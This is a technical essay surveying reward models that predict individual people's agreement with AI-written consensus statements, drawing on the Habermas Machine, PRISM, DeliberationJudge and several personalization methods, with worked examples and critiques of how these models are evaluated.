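The second of these projects had to leave out two measures because the public version of the data doesn't include participants' political leanings, although DeepMind asked about them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), which used data from 2,290 Habermas Machine participants, lists political affiliation among the questionnaire items, along with age, ethnicity, religion, education and income. Anyone using the public files to find statements that appeal to both left and right has to infer each participant's side from their opinions and ratings.

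### What PRISM offers and lacks

Both DeepMind datasets come from one country. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Every rating is linked to a detailed profile of the pseudonymous participant, including a short description of their values in their own words.

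PRISM records the rater's identity and the strength of each preference, both of which are lost in pooled preference pairs, although Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one person's score of 70 may not mean the same as another's. They asked for two-thirds of the conversations to be about either the participant's values or something controversial in the participant's community, so the data contain plenty of disagreement.

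PRISM is hard to use for consensus statements, mainly because participants chose their own prompts. Two people rarely rated the same text, so most texts have too few ratings to calculate a mean, a minimum or the share of people who agree. Some participants did ask about the same subjects. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, but the selection of models that answered changed from one conversation to the next.

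The slider also measures something other than endorsement, since a participant could give a balanced answer about abortion a high score for being informative without agreeing with any position on abortion. Descriptions of people's values, in which honesty, hard work and empathy were common themes, are weak evidence of their views on speed limits.

| | Bakker and colleagues | Tessler and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
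|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the rater | Opinion on each question | Opinion on each question, critique of a draft | General values, prompts of their own choice |
| Texts they judge | Statements written for their group | Initial and revised statements for their group | Chatbot answers |
| Form of judgement | Agreement and quality, 1–7 | Endorsement and quality ratings, rankings | "Terrible" to "Perfect", 1–100 |
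| Others judge the same text | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

PRISM could help a reward model learn how people's backgrounds and values relate to their tastes, but it can at best supplement data on whether they would endorse a statement.

### Whether simulated participants can replace people

Bakker and colleagues paid roughly £2 for each pair used to train the reward model, assuming the 2022 training sessions cost as much per participant as the test sessions. A language model can produce opinions and ratings for a tiny fraction of that, so simulating the participants with one is attractive.

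Synthetic text seems to help a little. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) worked on text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that software can measure how close two texts are. Standard embeddings tend to place "It should be legal" near "It should be illegal" because the wording is almost the same. The researchers had language models write opinions on 2,000 issues, then rewrite each opinion twice, once with the same stance in different words and once with the opposite stance in mostly the same words. They trained the embedding to place each opinion closer to the version with the same stance.

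The test data were 11 datasets of real people's ratings and votes. Before training on synthetic examples, the embedding placed the statement a person preferred closer to that person's own text 65.2% of the time. Training raised this to 68.6%. A simple adjustment fitted to real votes on each topic reached 77.6%. About 50 real comparisons per topic improved accuracy as much as the synthetic data did.

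A more ambitious approach is to simulate particular people. Jarrett and colleagues trained versions of Chinchilla on 1,332 group discussions from the Habermas Machine project to write the critique that a given participant would have written. In 330 further discussions, with different people and questions, they replaced either one or all of the real critiques with simulated ones, and the mediation system then wrote a revised statement. The participants' estimated agreement with that statement fell little or not at all when the simulated critiques came from the trained models, but fell significantly when they came from untrained models.

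This is encouraging, but the estimates of agreement came from a reward model, not from the participants. The reward model had learned from human ratings, so the evidence is somewhat circular as a case for doing without them. The evidence would also look the same if the reward model were insensitive to the changes a critique makes. Jarrett and colleagues also observed that the mediation system tends to disregard outlying critiques, so replacing a single critique may not matter much, whoever writes it. The experiment also used only real opinions. The researchers call for validation by people.

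*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, September 2026) gives more reason for doubt. Shao took 100 recorded group discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For each group, he created one language-model agent per participant, gave it the answer that participant had chosen before the discussion, and had the agents discuss the puzzle. He ran a DeepSeek model in ordinary chat and reasoning modes, and counted how often everyone in a group finished with the same answer.

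The rate of full consensus in the human groups ranges from 24.0% to 57.0%, depending on how one counts the members who never posted, about a fifth of the total. The fairest comparison probably uses the 45 human groups in which everybody spoke. Of these, 51.1% reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

Finding the right answer does not fully explain why the agents agreed. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, groups in reasoning mode agreed 98.7% of the time, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Agents from a second model family, Qwen, also agreed more often than people did, though by a smaller margin.

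Shao chose the 45-group comparison only after seeing the results, which would normally make it suspect. But a different method, based on the answers people actually submitted in 98 groups, produced almost identical gaps of 34.0 and 43.9 percentage points. The larger problem is that the puzzle, unlike a question about speed limits, has a correct answer. Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, in which the simulated participants converged *less* than the real ones. With only five groups and 20 people, that result is at most weak evidence.

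*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), a study of groups that mixed people with language-model agents, contains a similar hint. The agents changed what they expressed less than the people did. On the study's own measure, consensus was 0.534 with the main model and 0.725 with a weaker model that had less influence. The higher figure was close to that of human-led groups.

None of these experiments had simulated participants rate candidate consensus statements, so they don't measure the error a reward model would learn from such ratings. They do suggest that the error can go in either direction depending on the task. If so, no standard correction would remove it. Simulation looks more promising for piloting a study or extending a set of real ratings than for replacing them.

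### Who is missing from the data

The people in both DeepMind projects lived in the UK, and most had signed up to a crowdsourcing platform. They also had to type an opinion in English within five minutes. In the 2022 sessions, if someone missed that deadline, the system wrote candidate statements without their opinion. Bakker and colleagues also removed anyone who ran out of time more than once during the ratings. Slow typists and people less at ease in written English are therefore probably under-represented, even compared with other users of the platform. Tessler and colleagues recruited a demographically representative sample with the help of the Sortition Foundation, which selects people by stratified random sampling, but they used it to test the system in a virtual citizens' assembly.

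Bakker and colleagues recruited new people for every session to widen the range of opinions, so the data contain at most four opinions from anyone. That is too few to learn much about a person beyond what they wrote. The groups were also small, and each candidate statement condensed only a handful of opinions, so the ratings don't show how people respond to a statement meant to represent hundreds.

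PRISM gives some idea of how much the choice of participants can matter. Kirk and colleagues simulated different samples of people choosing one language model for everybody. When only men in the US sample chose, the average rating across the whole US sample tended to be lower than when a representative sample chose. Choices by samples of 100 white participants seemed to be better for the population as a whole than those by representative samples, but worse for non-white participants.

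An opinion-conditioned reward model is partly protected against this, but it can only learn how opinions relate to ratings among people who supplied both. Suppose members of some community have had bad experiences with the police and would reject any statement calling for stricter enforcement of speed limits. If few of them took part in the training sessions, and their written opinions mention only road safety, the model will predict their agreement from the ratings of other people who wrote much the same thing.

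## How a reward model is trained to predict agreement from a person's opinion

Bakker and colleagues included a person's written opinion in the reward model's input so that one network could score the same statement differently for different people. One of their test discussions shows why this is necessary. Four participants wrote opinions on whether to ban smoking in the home, then rated statements from four versions of the system. The first statement supported a ban in public places but not at home, the second supported a ban in homes with children present, and the third supported a ban in all homes. The fourth said a home ban was the wrong way to change people's habits.

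| Participant's opinion, in brief | Public places only | Homes with children | All homes | Wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ban is impossible to police, but discourage smoking near children | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2. Ban it in public, but homes are not the government's business | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Ban it everywhere | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4. Homes are private, though ban it around children | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

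Participants 1, 2 and 4 like the first statement best, while participant 3 prefers a ban in all homes. A network that receives only the question and the statements can't predict both preferences correctly.

### One opinion, one statement, one score

The reward model's input is a single text with three labelled parts: the question q, one person's opinion o, and a candidate statement s. The output is one number, r(q, o, s).

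The network is Chinchilla with an extra linear layer at the end. Chinchilla processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of each word in the statement can include information from the opinion that came before it. The linear layer multiplies the numbers in the final representation by learned weights and adds the results to give the score.

If a participant with opinion o rated statement a above statement b, the loss for that pair is

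loss = −log σ(r(q, o, a) − r(q, o, b))

This is the ordinary pairwise loss with the question and opinion written out. Both scores use the same person's opinion, so training only compares statements for one person at a time and does not determine how one person's scores relate to another's.

Including each person's opinion lets the model predict different choices for different people. Suppose the training data included participants 2 and 3 making opposite choices between the public-places statement and the ban in all homes. A model without opinions can do no better than score the two statements equally, for a total loss of 1.39. Adding opinions to the input allows the model to score each person's choice two points higher than the alternative, which reduces the total loss to 0.25.

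### Why the reward model takes one opinion at a time

The reward model receives only one person's opinion because each training example records one person's choice, whereas the generator receives all the opinions because it has to write one text from them. In the training sessions, participants could see their own opinion but not the others' while rating statements, so the other members' opinions could hardly have influenced a rating except through the statement itself. Adding them to the input would mainly have given the network more text to overfit to.

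Scoring each member separately also means that neither the size of the group nor the order of the opinions affects the reward model's input. The model simply runs once per member for each statement. The generator's input, by contrast, grows with every member, and it needed training examples with different numbers of opinions. The order in which its prompt lists the opinions could also affect the result, so Bakker and colleagues shuffled the opinions each time they sampled a statement.

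The drawback is that the model can't represent one member's influence on another. Participant 2 might accept a rule about children after hearing from participant 1, or oppose it more firmly after hearing from participant 3. Neither reaction can affect the score unless participant 2 has written about it. This matters little when people rate statements alone on a website, but it could matter a lot when a group discusses them.

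### Training on ten thousand pairs

Bakker and colleagues started training their reward model from the pretrained Chinchilla rather than from their fine-tuned generator, because the two models' prompts were too different for the generator's fine-tuning to help. Other projects have started from the fine-tuned generator instead.

The new linear layer starts with no useful weights, and its early errors could damage the layers beneath it. The researchers therefore trained it alone for the first tenth of an epoch (an epoch is one full pass through the training pairs). They then trained the last 25 layers, including the new one, and left the earlier layers unchanged. Leaving those layers unchanged saves computation and presumably limits how much a 70-billion-parameter network can memorise from so few examples.

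Even so, the overlap between pairs made the network overfit quickly, so the researchers stopped training it after 440 steps (about half an epoch) in the first round and 1,113 steps (about 0.8 of an epoch) in the second. Each step used eight pairs. The generator could train for more epochs, 14.3 in the first round and 9.6 in the second, because shuffling the opinions made each repetition slightly different.

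For the second round, the researchers started again from pretrained Chinchilla and trained on the pairs from both rounds. This was 57% more data than in the first round, and it raised accuracy on test questions by about one percentage point. They trained each version only once, so some of the gain may be due to chance. They stopped after this round because of its small gain and the cost of another.

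A smaller network may work nearly as well. The researchers also built a system from 1.4-billion-parameter models, with its own generator and reward model, and trained it on the data they had collected with the large one. In a test with 224 people, groups gave the large system's statements higher mean agreement 59.4% of the time. That is a modest advantage for a network fifty times the size, and the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the reward model, because the generators differed too.

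### Pairwise accuracy and six simple baselines

Bakker and colleagues measured the reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the statement the participant rated higher. They left out only exact ties. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

No model should be expected to reach 100%, because people don't always repeat their own ratings. A sensible ceiling would be how often a participant's two sets of ratings put a pair of statements in the same order, which can be calculated because participants rated everything twice.

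Both versions of the reward model beat six baselines on the test questions. One baseline always picks the longer statement. The other five pick the statement that shares more wording with the participant's opinion:

- Tf-idf similarity counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.
- ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.
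- BLEU combines sequences of several lengths and penalises short texts.

Shared wording is a plausible clue to whose opinion a statement reflects, because the generator sometimes copied participants' opinions. When asked whether the government should subsidise house prices, the full system returned a statement that repeated one participant's opinion word for word after the first sentence, including "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". Word overlap would correctly identify whose opinion that was. But it doesn't account for negation. "Smoking should be banned in the home" and "smoking should not be banned in the home" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

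The baselines are easy to beat, as the smoking example shows. The four participants' ratings give 22 untied pairs. Always picking the longer statement gets nine of them right, or 41%. Using one fixed ranking for everyone gets 17 right, or 77%, without using anybody's opinion. This ranking puts the public-places statement first, the one about children second, the "wrong method" statement third and the ban in all homes last. It is right on every pair for participants 1, 2 and 4, but on only one of six for participant 3.

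That ranking uses the ratings themselves, so 77% is not a fair target for a model that has never seen them. But it does show that a model can score well above chance without having learned anything about individuals. The ranking's errors also fall on the dissenter, whose reaction is the most important one to predict when searching for consensus. The most relevant comparison would be with a reward model trained on the same pairs without the opinions, but the six baselines don't include one.

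### The Habermas Machine's reward model

The reward model in the Habermas Machine is also a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, with the same basic design. Secondary accounts give its size as 1.4 billion parameters, the same as the small model in the 2022 comparison. Tessler and colleagues call it "relatively small and dated" in their 2026 essay.

The main change is that the researchers trained the reward model on participants' rankings of the statements. The simulated election also uses only rankings, so the model has to get each person's order right but not the gaps between scores.

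A ranking of four statements gives six pairs, each with a preferred statement. Training on rankings therefore includes the people with mild reactions whom the 2022 filter left out, but it also includes the noise in their near-ties. Anyone training on rankings can use the ratings from the same session to remove the closest pairs, but this excludes those participants again.

After the critique round, Tessler and colleagues select among the revised statements by the same process as before, but a participant's critique may be better evidence of whether they will agree with a statement than their original opinion is. If participant 4 wrote that the first draft ignored children, a score based only on the original opinion would give that objection too little weight.

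The small model predicted participants' rankings better than a large, state-of-the-art language model that the researchers prompted but did not fine-tune. In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to fine-tuning on human preferences for this task. That is plausible, since a general chatbot was probably trained on very few examples of people reacting to statements written on their behalf. But the test didn't include a large fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show how well one would do.

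### Testing whether the opinion matters

Any score of this kind can be split into two parts:

r(q, o, s) = g(q, s) + h(q, o, s)

Here g is the statement's general appeal, the average score it would get across many people's opinions, and h is the adjustment for one person. Training can lower the loss by adjusting either one. If h is zero, the model ignores the person's opinion and is equivalent to a pooled reward model. It will predict the same ranking for every member of a group, so no aggregation rule can account for the minority's different preferences.

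A reward model can learn a lot about what makes statements appeal to people in general. Tessler and colleagues found that a statement's length affected how participants ranked it, how strongly they endorsed it and how highly they rated its quality. A reward model that favours long statements may therefore predict real ratings correctly. This becomes a problem when most of the model's accuracy comes from features like length.

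Swapping participants' opinions separates individual fit from general appeal. The test scores the statements for participant 2 using participant 3's opinion, and vice versa, then measures how far accuracy falls. If it doesn't fall, the model has learned only general appeal. Both opinions should answer the same question, because an opinion on another topic, such as railways, would lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to individual fit.

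The clearest version of this test uses only pairs of statements on which two people disagree. For example, participant 2 prefers the public-places statement to the ban in all homes, and participant 3 prefers the reverse. A model that ignores opinions makes the same choice for both, so it is right about exactly one of them, and its accuracy over all such cases is 50%. Any higher accuracy must come from the opinions. Swapping the two opinions is unnecessary here because it would only turn right answers into wrong ones and vice versa, so an accuracy of 70% would become 30%.

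A model could still pass by inferring only who supports or opposes the proposal, which a single yes-or-no question would reveal more easily. A harder test would use pairs of statements that two people on the same side rank differently. Participants 1, 2 and 4 all oppose a home ban, but they never prefer opposite statements in this small example. Hundreds of groups should provide enough such disagreements to show whether the model uses anything in the opinion beyond its conclusion.

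Neither test needs new participants. Anyone with a trained reward model could run both on the public Habermas Machine data.

### What a short opinion leaves out

An opinion gives the reward model very little information for predicting agreement, even if the model makes full use of it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote about 65 words each, and they typically used some of those words to justify their position rather than to explain what they would accept.

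Several of the smoking ratings differ from what the participants' opinions would suggest. Participant 4 wanted to ban smoking around children but was neutral about a statement proposing that for homes. Participant 2 thought the government should not ban anything in people's homes but agreed with the same statement. Participant 3 wanted a ban everywhere but somewhat agreed with a statement that a home ban was the wrong method. That statement also called smoking a bad habit and a choice people make, both of which participant 3 had written, and this may explain the rating. Participant 3 may also have misread the statement. Four people on one question can't show how common such reversals are, but a model that interpreted these opinions sensibly would have got several pairs wrong.

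A better network cannot remove all of this error, because people who would write exactly what participant 2 wrote may still prefer different statements. If three quarters of them would prefer statement a to statement b, the loss is lowest when a's score is ln 3 (about 1.1 points) higher than b's, and the best possible accuracy on that pair is 75%. An opinion-conditioned reward model is therefore still a pooled model, but it pools only people who would write the same opinion, and those people are more alike when the opinion reveals more.

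The limit probably doesn't affect everyone equally. In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues argue that a fair system needs a reward model equally accurate for all participants, and warn that it may do worse for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. They compare this to an election in which some voters get a confusing ballot. The problem doesn't show up in an overall accuracy figure, just as the problem with participant 3 didn't show up in the 77% figure.

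They suggest that the system could show participants its predictions and let them make corrections, or ask a clarifying question when it is unsure about someone. Asking participant 2 "Would you accept a ban in homes with children?" would be more informative than another 65 words of general argument. But a single score doesn't show how unsure the model is. Two nearly equal scores might mean that the person doesn't care or that the opinion doesn't mention the subject. To know when to ask, the system would need a model that also estimates its uncertainty, for instance by predicting a range of scores.

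### A newer predictor trained on ratings

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and both DeepMind reward models are now outdated. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationJudge, a newer model with the same three inputs, to evaluate summaries of public consultations. The researchers had 4,500 people in the United States each write an opinion on one of ten questions. Each person then rated a machine-written summary of other people's opinions from 1 to 5 and compared it with a second summary.

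The DeepMind models give each summary a single score, while DeliberationJudge predicts four numbers between 0 and 1: how well the summary reflects the person's own perspective, how informative it is, how neutral it is, and whether the person would approve of policymakers using it. A low number for perspective means the person feels unrepresented, and a low number for approval means they disapprove. Pairwise training can't give a low score this kind of meaning, because the scores it produces have no fixed zero.

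The researchers trained the model with the Huber loss, which penalizes small errors as squared error does but large errors less heavily, to reduce the influence of outliers. They set the threshold between small and large errors at 1. Because predictions and targets both lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed that threshold, and the loss is just half the squared error. This does little harm, since least-squares regression recovers average ratings.

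On held-out answers, the rank correlation between DeliberationJudge's predictions and people's judgements averaged about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best prompted language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeliberationJudge is built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder that predates today's chatbots. A larger version of DeBERTa and fine-tuned language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters did worse on all four measures. Together with the Habermas Machine result, this suggests that training on a few thousand judgements from people doing the actual task helps more than using a bigger network, at least compared with the prompted models of 2024 and 2025.

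A correlation of 0.48 is moderate, as the researchers acknowledge, and it probably overstates how well the model captures individual views. Six people judged each of the 750 summaries, and the researchers divided the 4,500 sets of answers at random into training and test data. Nearly every summary in the test data therefore also appeared in the training data, with other people's ratings. A network could do quite well by learning which summaries people generally liked (the general appeal g). Putting all the answers about a summary in either the training data or the test data would prevent this.

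The opinion has some effect on DeliberationJudge's scores. When the researchers used software to pick out opinions that were unusual for their topic, the model predicted that summaries would represent the people who wrote them slightly less well, by about 0.036 on the scale from 0 to 1. For groups of opinions picked at random, the gap was about 0.001. But the people who wrote the unusual opinions never rated the summaries, so the result doesn't show whether the predictions change by the right amount.

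No one in the study rated agreement with a proposed common position. Someone can find that a summary represents their view fairly and still refuse to endorse it, because it represents the opposing view fairly too. To predict endorsement, developers would have to retrain the model on ratings of consensus statements, but they could keep the same inputs and regression loss.

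## Other ways of telling the model whose agreement to predict

A written opinion is direct evidence of what someone thinks about a question, but participants have to write a new one for each question. Researchers who personalise chatbots want to predict which of two replies a particular user will prefer. Chatbot users rarely write statements of their opinions, so the researchers have tried other ways of representing a person.

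| What represents the person | What a new participant must supply | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| An ID number, or a separate model | Many comparisons, then a new round of training | Chatbot replies, summaries of Reddit posts |
| Demographic details | A short questionnaire | Chatbot replies |
| A vector inferred from past choices | Some past comparisons | Chatbot replies, summaries of Reddit posts |
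| Personal weights on shared features | 10 to 30 comparisons | Chatbot replies, with simulated users |
| A text summary of past choices | Roughly 5 to 15 comparisons | Chatbot replies |
| A reflective dialogue | About a quarter of an hour of conversation | A farming game, driving dilemmas |
| A written opinion in a language model's prompt | The opinion | Candidate consensus statements |

Only the last method in the table has been tested on candidate consensus statements. The other results show how well a method captures people's tastes in chatbot replies or their judgements of a machine's behaviour. Those tastes and judgements may be a poor guide to whether the same people would endorse a statement made in their name.

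### Rater identity and demographics

The simplest label is an ID number. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods, one of which puts the annotator's ID in front of the prompt. If annotator 4 keeps choosing the shorter text, the network can learn to associate that ID with brevity. Another method trains a separate reward model on each person's comparisons. Neither method can predict a newcomer's preferences until that person has supplied comparisons and the developers have trained again.

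A method from 2024 gives each annotator a learned vector, a list of numbers that the network receives along with the prompt, and trains on a mixture of two losses:

loss = α × (loss with the annotator's own vector) + (1 − α) × (loss with a generic vector)

The generic part makes the network learn what annotators have in common, so the personal vectors only need to capture the differences. A newcomer can get the generic scores immediately, but those are just a pooled model's scores.

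In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used annotators' identities to make a collective decision. Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item. Whoever runs it then chooses how many jury seats go to annotators with particular characteristics. The system fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts each juror's decision, and repeats this for many juries. Its verdict is the median of the juries' mean predictions.

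Jury learning is an early example of predicting individual judgements first and then combining them, and someone has to decide openly whose judgement counts. But the jurors all come from the dataset. For a group of five people outside it, the system could only substitute jurors with the same characteristics. Those jurors may not share the group's views, since the three people who disagreed about speed limits could well have been the same age and sex and from the same town.

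Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested how much a user's demographics help a language model predict which of two chatbot replies the user preferred. They used pairs of replies from the PRISM dataset and three sizes of Llama model. Adding demographics raised accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% for the smallest model and from 52.8% to 54.1% for the middle one, but lowered it from 54.4% to 53.9% for the largest.

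All of these figures are close to chance, partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five prompted language models disagreed strongly. That filtering removes the easy cases for any prompted model. Even allowing for this, demographics added little.

### A vector inferred from past choices

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces a vector for a new user without retraining. As Dong and colleagues describe it, an encoder network compresses a user's past comparisons into a latent vector z, whose numbers have no predefined meaning. A decoder network then takes z, the prompt x and a reply y and outputs a score, r(x, y, z). Because the two networks train together, the encoder learns to keep information that helps predict choices.

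"Variational" means that the encoder outputs a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. Ideally the distribution is wide after two comparisons and narrows with more. A consensus system could use the width to decide which member to ask a clarifying question, though the chatbot comparisons did not test this.

Group preference optimization, another method in both comparisons, trains a small network on data from many users to predict a person's preferences directly from a few of their past examples. Dong and colleagues tested it on new users with 30 to 300 comparisons each, and it was nearly as accurate as separate models trained on each user's full data. But these users were simulated with existing reward models, so their preferences were always consistent.

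Real people were harder to predict. On the PRISM pairs that Ryan and colleagues selected, variational preference learning was right about 58% of the time, and group preference optimization was right 55% to 56% of the time. The typical user in this set had supplied 22 comparisons.

### Personal weights on shared features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, represent a person by a short list of weights. The network computes the same features of a text for everybody, and each person h weights them differently:

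r_h(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the features of reply y to prompt x, and w₁ to w_d are that person's weights. Suppose statements about smoking have just two features: how much they restrict people and how much they protect children. Ann's weights are −1 and 1, and Ben's are 1 and 0.

| Statement | Restriction | Protection | Ann's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
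| Ban in public places only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban in homes with children | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ban in all homes | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Ann prefers the ban in homes with children. For her, it is one point ahead of the public-places statement, so under the Bradley–Terry model she has a 73% chance of choosing it between the two. Ben prefers a ban in all homes.

A newcomer, Cal, chooses the public-places statement over the one about children, and the one about children over the ban in all homes. The second choice implies that Cal's weight on restriction is negative, because the two statements protect children equally. The first implies that any positive weight on protecting children is less than half the size of that negative weight. If the choices are reliable, these two comparisons rule out most of the weights Cal could have.

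In the real model, the network learns the features during training, along with each rater's weights, and nobody names them. To add a new rater, the developers freeze the features and fit only that rater's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on chatbot replies with simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, prompted with the same ten examples, did no better than chance. This comparison probably overstates the trained model's advantage, because few real people choose replies by their number of adverbs, and a prompted language model is unlikely to infer such a rule. On another version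 of the data, the method scored 61.6%, compared with a published 61.5% for variational preference learning.

Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled reward model did no better than the pooled model itself. If training ignores who made each choice, the features may not capture what people disagree about, and fitting weights later cannot fix that.

Barreto and colleagues also analysed how many people a training set needs. Suppose m raters each make n comparisons. When m is large, their bound on the gap between the error in training and the error on new people is proportional to

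√((W/n + B) / m)

W is how much the loss varies, on average, among one person's comparisons, and B is how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person shrink only the W term. With a fixed budget of k = n × m comparisons, the fraction inside the root becomes (W + nB)/k, so taking ten comparisons each from 100 people instead of one each from 1,000 makes the B term ten times as large.

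This favours recruiting many people and asking little of each, as Bakker and colleagues did when they brought in new participants for every session. A model with personal weights instead favours asking more of each person, since one comparison reveals very little about a rater's weights.

For consensus statements, the main difficulty is finding a source for a newcomer's comparisons. Someone who has just compared ten pairs of statements about speed limits has already done much of what the reward model was supposed to do for them. Comparisons from earlier questions would avoid this if the weights carried over to the new one. A dislike of restrictions might well carry over from smoking to speed limits, but it wouldn't help much with a question about where to build a railway.

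### A text summary of past choices

A summary in plain language has the advantage that the person can read it and object. SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues propose, builds one in stages:

- A language model sees some of the user's past comparisons, suggests why the user might prefer one reply, and predicts the choice. The system discards the reasoning whenever the prediction is wrong.
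- It repeats this ten times with different subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
- The language model turns those explanations into a persona, a short description of what the user likes.
- Finally, the system picks the past comparisons that are most useful as examples and puts them in the prompt with the persona.

With the largest Llama model, the full procedure raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% for users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. The persona seems to have contributed little to these gains. Using only the persona lowered accuracy to 53.7% on Chatbot Arena and 53.8% on PRISM, while using only the examples worked at least as well as the full procedure. Personas did help some of the smaller models.

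Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with PRISM users' own descriptions of what they wanted from a chatbot. A language model judged that 56% of the largest model's personas strongly matched their own user's description, but 46% to 47% also matched a random user's, so many personas were apparently vague enough to fit almost anyone. When the researchers clustered the Chatbot Arena personas, the biggest groups were about analytical depth, structured information and curiosity. Only eight personas fell under social and environmental concerns. Such personas could be used to predict whether someone will find a consensus statement well written, but hardly whether they will agree with it.

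PLUS (Nam et al., 2026) also conditions a reward model on a text summary of the user's preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares it with other methods on three benchmarks, but all three use simulated users, whose preferences come either from assigned priorities, such as different aspects of reply quality, or from a mix of existing reward models.

### A reflective dialogue

People may not have a settled preference to report. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) therefore had a language model help each participant work out a preference, then used the conversation as the prompt for another language model acting as judge.

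Their first study concerned a simple farming game in which a computer-controlled character picks apples near other characters' orchards. Participants decided whether it behaved respectfully. The system showed each person a few varied episodes and asked for comments. It then suggested which features the person seemed to care about and which others they might consider, and asked for a response. Next it looked for the episode on which the judge was least certain, using

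uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

A judge split 50–50 has an uncertainty of 1, and one split 90–10 has an uncertainty of 0.2. The participant explained their verdict on the episode with the highest uncertainty, and the system added the explanation to the conversation.

With 21 participants, the dialogue raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on respectful and disrespectful episodes) from 59% to 68%. The comparison system also used examples and explanations but had no reflective exchange. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should spare, and accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. That gain is uncertain with so few people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 27 percentage points.

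Small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person scored 59% in the first study and 79% in the second, where they did much better than the dialogue. The participants agreed more with each other about the driving dilemmas, and the networks received a list of each dilemma's features. A dialogue therefore seems most useful when people differ widely and have little time to label examples.

During the dialogue, several participants also revised their idea of respect after seeing an unexpected episode or a suggestion from the system. They labelled the test episodes afterwards, so part of the gain may come from participants becoming easier to predict. In a deliberation, such changes of mind could be welcome or worrying, depending on whether the system helped participants think or supplied the ideas itself.

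Two features of the method would suit consensus statements. The judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, so its predictions directly estimate the share of people who agree, which Bradley–Terry scores can't do. The uncertainty measure also offers a way to choose the clarifying question that Tessler and colleagues would like to ask. But the dialogues take more of participants' time, averaging 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, compared with five minutes or less for a written opinion.

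### Prompted language models as predictors

A developer can give a general language model a person's opinion and ask it to predict that person's reaction, without further training. This needs no ratings and works on any topic covered in the model's original training data.

The model doesn't even have to answer a question. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, a language model prompted with person i's opinion represents that person, and a statement's score is the log-probability of its text:

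U_i(s) = β × Σ log π_i(next token, given the text so far)

The sum runs over the statement's tokens (words or parts of words), π_i is the probability that the prompted model assigns to each one, and β is a scaling factor. Every token adds a negative number, so the score penalizes length. When β is 1, a 20-token statement whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores −13.9, while a 40-token statement whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 scores −20.4. Dividing by length would fix this, but the score would still measure how likely the person is to write the statement, and people often endorse things they would never have written.

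In the small test on abortion, the correlation between such probabilities and people's ratings was somewhat low. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al.) instead prompts a language model to write the statement that best serves the least satisfied person, as part of a method for representing a whole population. The model must implicitly judge how everyone would react, and the method assumes that it does this correctly.

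Trained models have mostly predicted better, as the Habermas Machine's reward model did on group statements and DeliberationJudge did on summaries of public opinion. The language models that Jarrett and colleagues used to write participants' critiques also worked better after training.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) tested a related use of prompting on LaMP-4, a benchmark of personal writing style. A four-billion-parameter model, given a description of the user, compared 30 candidate texts in a knockout tournament. It picked the candidate closer to the user's own wording 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. Its final choices overlapped with the user's text 1.3% more than random choices did, while a trained reward model's choices overlapped 15.5% more. However, style is hard to infer from a description, and the prompted model was small.

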